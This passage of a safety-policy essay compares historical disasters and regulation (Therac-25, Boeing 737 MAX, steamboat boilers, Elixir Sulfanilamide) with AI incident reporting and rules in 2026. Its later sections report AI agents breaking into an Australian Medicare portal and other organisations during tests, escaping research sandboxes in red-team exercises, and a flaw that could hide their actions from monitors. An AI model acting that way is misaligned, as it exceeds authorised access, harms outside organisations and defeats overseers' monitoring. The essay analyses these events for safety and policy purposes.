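Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because the cases were disasters. They accept that such cases can show how standards slip but not how often this ends in failure. If four-fifths of all complex organisations tolerated some breaches of their own standards, three picked at random would all show the pattern about half the time, even if it had nothing to do with accidents. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the pattern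 in every industry examined, but researchers studying normalization of deviance are likely to choose places where they expect to find it.

By 2003, foam had fallen off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. That year, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more people. The case shows that an organisation can repeat this pattern even after a famous disaster and a public inquiry, though it does not show how common the pattern is. AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA did in 1986, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, but Columbia suggests that such knowledge may not be enough.

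### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and crews constantly checked one another's work. In one often-told story, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck. The ship sent its aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

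Kroll and colleagues describe the same habits in this research: staff treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, and the organisation makes clear who decides. The researchers in these studies chose organisations because they seemed to succeed, which is the opposite fault to that of disaster studies. Without comparable organisations that failed, it is hard to tell which habits made the difference.

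The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme offers a better comparison. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. After the last of these, the USS Thresher, it introduced strict checks on everything that keeps water out of the hull. It has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. The USS Scorpion sank in 1968, but the Navy had postponed its certification work so that it could return to service sooner. Experts still dispute why the Scorpion sank, and submarine design has improved for other reasons too, but such a large and lasting drop in losses is hard to explain without the programme.

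The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so seemed highly reliable, and found a long series of narrow escapes. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

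In this case a safety system created the danger. Sagan argued that backups can interact in unexpected ways, and that organisations often learn little from near misses because their members have reasons to play them down. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never claimed that accidents were always avoidable. On that reading, the two views are similar. Good habits probably reduce accidents, but a long period without an accident may be partly luck.

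AI companies can give commendations like the sailor's more easily than they can match the carrier's record. Carrier crews launch familiar types of aircraft thousands of times, while an AI company may replace its most powerful model within months. With less experience to rely on, the company has more reason to investigate unexpected behaviour.

### Signs that a reviewer can check

An auditor, a board member or a new manager can look for slipping standards without waiting for an accident. These signs leave traces in ordinary records:

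- **Exceptions that never expire.** List every waiver with its reason and end date, and count how many staff have renewed without new evidence. NASA's six waivers in a row would have stood out.
- **Objections without a written answer.** Check who answered each one and whether that person was also responsible for the deadline. Barkett and colleagues recommend that objections also go to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to deliver.
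- **Tests that changed after a bad result.** When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped to bring it down.
- **Milder words for the same problem.** Compare the first report of a fault with the latest. If "unexpected" has become "within experience" and nobody has found the cause, people have probably just got used to it.
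- **Warnings that travel slowly.** Choose an old incident and compare the date when someone first noticed it with the date when a person who could stop the work found out. At OpenAI the gap was more than five weeks.
- **Work that continues when the evidence is unclear.** Ask what happens if nobody can show whether an alarm is real.
- **Safety reviewers who never delay anything.** Their products may all be excellent, but Kroll and colleagues warn that an official critic without independence, information or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

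Managers can make some of these signs harder to ignore by agreeing in advance when work must stop. Kroll and colleagues give the example of engineers at large internet companies, who set an "error budget" for how much a service may fail in a given period. Once the service has used up its budget, the engineers delay new features. Leaders can often overrule this, but they must then explain their decision in a written review, which makes it difficult to make an exception quietly.

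Most organisations will show one or two of these signs, so a reviewer learns more from counting them every few months than from finding one. For the invoice assistant, it is useful to count how many payments exceeded $2,000 each month and how many of those someone confirmed with the supplier by phone. If the first number rises while the second stays the same, the organisation is enforcing the limit less strictly, even if every payment has reached the right account.

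## Reporting failures and stopping use

Suppose the invoice assistant sends ten payments a month to the wrong accounts, and its million users work at 10,000 companies of equal size. The chance that even one company sees two or more wrong payments in the same month is less than half a percent. An affected company will probably see one odd payment and blame a typing error. Somebody has to collect reports from all the companies to see the pattern, then warn the other customers and decide whether to stop the assistant.

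### The Therac-25

In late 1982 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Hospitals had only eleven of the machines, and the overdoses happened at four hospitals.

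An older model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if the machine was not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software written over several years by one programmer. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but did not explain the figure.

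| Date | Hospital | How AECL responded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | A hospital physicist asked whether the machine could fail to spread its beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty switch, improved it and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL sent two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible and wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries. |
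| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem. |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL confirmed the fault after the hospital's physicist had reproduced it. |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | AECL announced further changes to the machine. |

The first patient told the technician that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was not possible. She had probably received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She lost a breast and the use of an arm. After the second overdose, AECL told hospitals to check part of the machine by eye, but the hospitals say nobody told them a patient had been hurt.

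These assurances made later injuries harder to recognise. At Yakima a patient developed striped burns on her hip, and the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that AECL's claim about how much safer the machine had become had kept them from suspecting it. The hospital at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. By the rule of three, which gives an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence when no events have been seen, that record is compatible with an overdose rate as high as about one patient in 167.

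Leveson and Turner give Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, most of the credit for finding the fault that killed two patients there. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software missed any correction finished within that time. The machine could then fire a beam meant for X-rays without the equipment that normally absorbs most of it. Hager and the operator practised until they could produce the fault at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

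Another clue had come from the University of Chicago, where a Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students started using it. After hearing about Tyler, a physicist at the university found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries were triggering the same software error. The older machine's protective circuits had made the error a nuisance instead of a danger, so nobody had treated the blown fuses as a warning.

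US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress changed this in 1990, after government auditors found that the FDA learned of less than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If someone had connected the first two overdoses and restricted the machine, hospitals might have avoided the other four.

After Tyler, AECL first had hospitals disable the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while AECL revised its repair plan. A different software error then caused the sixth overdose. In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and the halt lasted until August. AECL finally added hardware protection that did not depend on finding every software error.

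Leveson and Turner acknowledge that there is no simple rule for when to forbid a machine that also saves lives. They are firmer about repairs, warning that in complex software "there will always be another bug". Not all manufacturers kept to the lesson about hardware backups. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson found that software often controlled the backups still in use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

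The regulator knew of the danger in the 737 MAX and estimated it, but let the plane keep flying. Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design to compete with a new Airbus, and the engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the plane pitched up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

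Boeing wanted airlines to be able to treat the plane as another 737, which would save them the cost of training pilots in simulators. In 2016 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

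The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote the full account of the investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. In a real flight, he might have lost the plane. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA or the airlines about it.

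On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do, but removed mention of MCAS from the draft. Most pilots learned that MCAS existed from a message Boeing sent to airlines on 10 November, after the airlines asked for more information. Later that month Boeing told American Airlines pilots that a repair might take about six weeks.

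In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, a fleet of 4,800 Boeing 737 MAX planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. It expected the repair by July 2019 and let the planes fly in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from two 737 MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so.

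The four factors of the harm model help explain why the 132 days between the crashes mattered. In that time, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes, including the one that crashed in Ethiopia, so the number in service grew from about 240 to 387. The severity was close to the maximum, because a crash was likely to kill everyone on board. The time until correction had grown from Boeing's six weeks to the FAA's eight months.

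The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is a rate of about one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years (one aircraft-year is one plane in service for one year). The fleet flew about 113 aircraft-years between the crashes, so at that rate the chance of another crash in that period was only about 1 percent. The decision to keep flying is therefore easier to understand than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests.

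But the estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS went wrong. If it had assumed that half would fail, the same calculation would have given a 45 percent chance. There was already reason to doubt the assumption, because the first crash had happened after fewer than 200 aircraft-years and Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly in a test. The FAA knew about the crash, though apparently not about the test.

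The FAA could have reduced the exposure between the crashes by about a quarter by stopping deliveries, or eliminated it by grounding the fleet. The FAA's head later told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He then acknowledged in writing that the agency had known a faulty sensor had set off MCAS.

Boeing and the FAA reviewed the system after the 737 MAX's first crash and found no breach of the rules, but this did not show that the plane was safe. Before letting the plane fly again in November 2020, the FAA required simulator training for pilots and software that compared readings from two sensors.

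### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation already had a good way to collect warnings, but they did not always reach other airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

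The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over the reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Four features encourage people to use it:

- **Confidentiality.** NASA's analysts can phone the person who sent a report to ask for details. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.
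- **Limited immunity.** If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but waives the penalty, provided that the person reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no other recent violation. Crimes and accidents get no such protection.
- **An independent host.** NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines and does not sell airliners.
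- **Published findings.** NASA sends alerts to organisations that can correct a hazard. It also publishes a monthly bulletin and a searchable database, so people can see what their reports achieve.

Reports to the system are voluntary, so they can't show how common a problem is, and NASA can't order anyone to act on them. In November 2018, between the two crashes, a 737 MAX captain filed a report calling the plane's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", but the plane kept flying.

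Better reporting can still prevent large losses. Suppose the maker of the invoice assistant will stop it after the second report of a wrong payment. If customers report only one wrong payment in ten, the second report will arrive after about two months, and they will have lost about $400,000 by then. If they report half, it will arrive after about 12 days, and they will have lost about $80,000.

### Reporting AI incidents

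Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. They describe the aviation system as anonymous, but it is more accurate to call it confidential, because an analyst can't ask an anonymous person a follow-up question. AI has no close equivalent yet. The best-known public collection of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on press reports, so it misses most failures that stay inside a company.

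A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a near miss would usually not count. In aviation, most of the reports collected are of near misses. The law protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, but it does not create a confidential reporting service like NASA's.

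Immunity for reporting failures would need to work differently for AI companies than for pilots. Sparing a pilot a penalty in return for an honest report is reasonable because the pilot gains little from the mistake. A company given the same immunity might avoid paying for harm it had profited from. A better rule would protect the engineer who reports a failure but leave the company liable to the people it harmed.

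### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into several Australian government websites while searching for answers during testing. One was a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it obtained statistics that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament in November:

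| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model accessed the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had logged the incident internally by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the government | 84 |
| 11 September | An official saw the email | 85 |
| Late September | The prime minister told the public | About 100 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach, and did so only because it was reviewing old activity after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It then took at least 29 days to tell the government, when it emailed a publicly listed address. During those weeks, officials did not know about the breach, so they could not examine their logs or look for other intruders who had found the same weakness.

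OpenAI said the model did not access personal health records or sensitive data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". Their lack of sophistication suggests that other intruders could have got in too.

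Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". It now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly, and it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

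Some early notices will be false alarms, and an organisation that receives many false alarms may stop reading notices carefully. A short first message can reduce this problem by separating what the company knows from what it suspects and giving a date for the next update. The company should also make sure that someone responsible has read the message.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Anthropic announced a narrower pause at the end of that month. In September OpenAI paused training again, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

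| What stopped | Trigger | Scope | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Training models for release, and the largest planned training run | The first resumed after two weeks, and the largest run began on 28 August |
| Anthropic's tests and training, August | Its models had broken into real organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
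| OpenAI's training, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after repairs and with internet access blocked |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests | The public release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |

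The September pause is the best documented. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI tested them by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may still exist.

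One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security risk. They did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed until OpenAI reported the flaw.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

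### Did precaution work?

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that it did. The company found the problem in tests and gave up a planned release before the public could use the model. The September pause also led to real repairs. OpenAI lost time during each pause while its competitors kept working.

A less favourable reading is that companies stop only after harm. OpenAI paused in August after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic paused after its models had broken into three organisations. The weaknesses that OpenAI's agents found in September were probably already there when it restarted training in August. Like AECL after the overdoses at Tyler, OpenAI may have repaired only the faults it knew about.

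The order of events slightly favours the first reading. An attack on an outside company triggered OpenAI's August pause, while an escape that OpenAI says it contained and a bad test result triggered the later decisions. If companies keep stopping at these earlier signs, they are learning. But three decisions in about two months are very few, and OpenAI made the last two while politicians and the press were watching closely. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar warnings they received without stopping.

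A restart is more convincing when the company does not approve it alone. AECL needed the FDA's agreement and revised its repair plan five times over 13 months. OpenAI decided on its own to resume training after 11 days. Software in a research environment is quicker to repair than a hospital machine, so the shorter pause may have been long enough. OpenAI could have given better evidence of this by letting METR and Redwood repeat the attacks before training resumed.

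## Turning early lessons into rules

A company can end a voluntary precaution, such as OpenAI's training pause, whenever it wants, so governments eventually have to decide which practices to make binding, who should check them and how soon to start. Steam boilers and medicines are useful precedents because Americans tried several kinds of rules for them and kept some record of the deaths.

### Explosions on the rivers

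Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure boilers. When these exploded, the boat was usually at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during a stop to save time, but the engine drove the pump that supplied the boilers with water, so the pump stopped when the engine did. As the water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people on US steamboats between 1816 and 1848.

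The states acted first. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and five others followed, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws achieved little because each covered only travel within one state. In Congress, a bill to look into outlawing high-pressure boilers failed soon after an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824. After another explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate the causes. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded.

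In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety law that year. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why the law was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the Act gave them no criteria. Their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. The Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

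The Steamboat Act of 1852 set up a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Once a year, inspectors filled each boiler with water and pumped it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The Act limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, let inspectors license engineers, and required a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* pointed out that the Act exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons.

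The figures below are averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Federal law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | None | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | Act of 1838 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | Act of 1838 | 8 | 105 |
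| 1853–57 | Act of 1852 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | Act of 1852 | 2.2 | 42 |

The rate of explosions seems to have halved after the weak Act of 1838, but it had been just as low in 1831 and 1832, before any federal law. Langlois and colleagues found that the Act had no statistically significant effect. They were replying to the historian John G. Burke, whose 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" described an unregulated system that failed until the government stepped in. They argued that travel had been getting safer all along as builders improved boilers and crews learned to run them.

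Estimates show a clear effect from the 1852 Act. If the earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 131 steamboat explosions between 1853 and 1860, but they had 47. At the average of 12 deaths per explosion in those years, the difference is about 1,000 lives. The gap narrowed over time, from 77 percent fewer explosions than expected in 1853 to about 42 percent fewer in 1860. Without the Act, explosions on the same trend would have fallen to the 1853 level in about 1864, so the Act may have brought the improvement forward by about 11 years.

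These estimates come from a first draft and depend on the trend continuing. Better pumps and water gauges also spread at about the time of the Act, and any sudden benefit from them would look like an effect of the law. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. The rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in the whole of 1852, so the higher figure is either wrong or mostly made up of deaths on other waters.

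Boiler inspection did not remove the other dangers of steamboat travel. Osborne, summarising a report in Scientific American, gives 487 steamboat deaths for the first eleven months of 1860, including 308 in collisions and 93 in explosions. In April 1865, boilers exploded on the Sultana, killing more than 1,500 people. The boat was carrying more than 2,200, and nobody had enforced its legal capacity of 376.

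One measure that failed under the 1852 Act was the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury promoted. It contained a metal alloy that was supposed to melt and give a warning when a boiler got too hot. Hundreds of steamboats had one by 1855. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the guard apparently worked badly, and that engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. It was gone by the early 1860s. The pressure test lasted longer, probably because it specified what a boiler had to withstand and let engineers decide how to build one.

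### Insurers and the boiler code

The 1852 Act did not cover boilers in factories. In 1866 a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to HSB, its modern successor, the idea was that insurance gave owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and gave the company a reason to inspect them well. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for actuaries in about 1916, Fitch puts the cost of inspection at about half of all premiums. He reproduces a table of nearly 179,000 defects that inspectors found in 1915. The inspectors judged 22,077 of these dangerous, including 453 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge.

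Each of those discoveries may have prevented an explosion, but insurance reached only the owners who bought it. Early policies covered the boiler, the machinery and the building, so the insurer did not lose money when a worker died. Hartford's records for 1880 list 170 explosions and 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. By 1897 a boiler exploded every day on average. The number of boilers was also growing fast, so the risk from each one may have fallen.

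On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to the New England Historical Society, inspectors had checked the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month before. A Hartford manager blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", quoted in J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Engineers generally attribute the explosion to a crack hidden where two steel plates overlapped. More inspections of the same kind would not have found the crack, but a different joint might have prevented it.

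Massachusetts passed a law on the construction and operation of boilers in 1907, after engineers overcame manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then wrote a national code, which it published in 1915 as a 114-page book. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate rules for locomotives, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The code required large boilers to have a joint without overlapping plates. It became law where states and cities adopted it, and it gave their inspectors the criteria that the Act of 1838 had lacked.

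The effect of the code is harder to measure than that of the 1852 Act, because factories were also replacing their own boilers with electricity. Some evidence suggests that inspection alone had reached its limits. Inspectors judged 9.6 percent of the defects they found in 1906 to be dangerous, and 12.3 percent in 1915. They may have become stricter, but the figures give no sign that owners were buying or keeping safer boilers.

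### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The first US drug law, from 1906, dealt mainly with false labels and contamination and did not require anyone to test a new drug for safety. By 1937 a bill to replace it had been stuck in Congress for years.

That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a successful treatment for infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company tested the mixture in its laboratory for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. A few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was poisonous, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol damaged kidneys.

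Reports of the first deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October 1937, about five weeks after the first shipments. Massengill asked for the elixir back but did not at first mention that it could kill. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search, and they recovered most of the 240 gallons. People had drunk less than six gallons, which killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

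Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. The company's owner said he did not feel that there was "any responsibility on our part".

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. According to the FDA, the public outcry had pushed the bill through Congress and changed its provisions on drugs. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. That requirement helped the FDA keep thalidomide off the American market, and the disaster the drug caused abroad then helped pass the 1962 law. That law required companies to prove that their drugs work, even though the disaster was about safety, partly because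 Congress had already been working on a bill about drug prices and effectiveness.

### Do safety rules come only after deaths?

In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) argue that regulation has historically required major disasters, such as the Brockton explosion and the sinking of the Titanic. The steamboat and drug laws fit this pattern, but they also show that deaths are not enough to produce a law. Congress did not pass the steamboat bills proposed after the explosions of 1824 and 1830. In Britain, private associations began inspecting boilers after a disastrous explosion in 1854, but Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901.

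Governments sometimes make rules without deaths to prompt them. The US rules for recombinant DNA research that followed the Asilomar conference came before the research had hurt anyone. Congress required licences for commercial nuclear reactors in 1954, before the country had any. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for an AI disaster.

Early rules were easier in the first two cases because biologists and nuclear developers could not easily go ahead without the government's permission. Biologists depended on its grants, and it controlled nuclear fuel. AI companies depend on the government much less. Rules written before anyone has died may also be easier to delay, since there are no victims or bereaved families to object.

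A disaster seems to have more effect on when a law passes than on whether anyone thinks of it. Reformers had already drafted much of what Congress passed in 1938 and 1962. Legislators in a hurry will probably use whatever is ready, which is a practical reason to write good rules before they are politically possible.

### Four instruments compared

Governments and companies have four main ways to turn a precaution into a lasting practice:

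| Instrument | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Dangers the company already takes seriously, sometimes before any law could | The company drops it when competition makes it expensive |
| Insurance and liability | Dangers that cost the owner or insurer money | Victims can't trace the harm, the owner can't pay or nobody buys insurance |
| Technical standard | Known design faults, including some that an inspector can't see later | It prescribes a bad device, becomes outdated or remains optional |
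| Licensing with inspection | Unsafe products before people use them, and worn or altered ones afterwards | Inspectors lack criteria, skill or independence, or good products wait too long |

These instruments cover one another's weaknesses. The Act of 1838 combined inspection with liability but had no standard, so inspectors did not know what to look for. Hartford had inspectors and standards but could not compel anyone to use them. When states adopted the ASME code, they had a standard and the power to enforce it. The riverboat inspectors' fees and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft showed that independence matters as much as the power to enforce.

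Insurance is less promising for AI than for boilers. Boilers usually exploded one at a time, so an insurer could pay for a few explosions out of thousands of premiums. A fault in a popular AI agent could affect every customer in the same week. Insurers also need a record of losses to set a price, and AI companies have little loss history to give them. Even for boilers, Fitch thought the size of a possible catastrophe was as impossible to estimate as that of an earthquake, and recommended the best inspection available. An insurer that covers AI losses would still have a reason to demand basic precautions, such as backups and payment limits.

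### Where AI rules stand

By December 2026, AI rules ranged from company promises to laws with large fines. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

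The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. Starting on time would have risked repeating the mistake of 1838. But the delay leaves people without that protection while employers and others build these systems into their work.

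New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The reporting rule should catch incidents that a company recognises and admits to, but the Act does not require the company to get permission before releasing a model. Illinois has passed an AI audit law, which brings outside inspection closer. As with riverboat inspection, its value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, what standard they apply, and whether they can test a system or only read about it.

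The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, addresses similar issues, but no court can make a company comply with it. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could still lead to useful habits and serve as a model for a later law, as the engineers' boiler code did.

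Anthropic's policy shows how a voluntary commitment can weaken. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. This is also the best argument for a binding rule, which would apply to its competitors too. Anthropic paused some training in August 2026, so a company may pause without a pledge, but others can't rely on it to do so.

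| Rule | Closest instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Inspection | No approval before release |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Technical standards and inspection | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Illinois audit law | Inspection | Depends on the auditors' independence and access |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mandatory reporting | Depends on what companies notice and report |
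| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | No legal force |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary commitment | The company can rewrite it |

### Whether to wait

The best argument for waiting is that early rules may address the wrong danger. In 1824 many people wanted to ban high-pressure boilers, but by 1832 explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people. The Franklin Institute's experiments gave legislators a much better understanding of the problem. A rule can also require a poor device, as happened with the safety guard, or hold back a better one.

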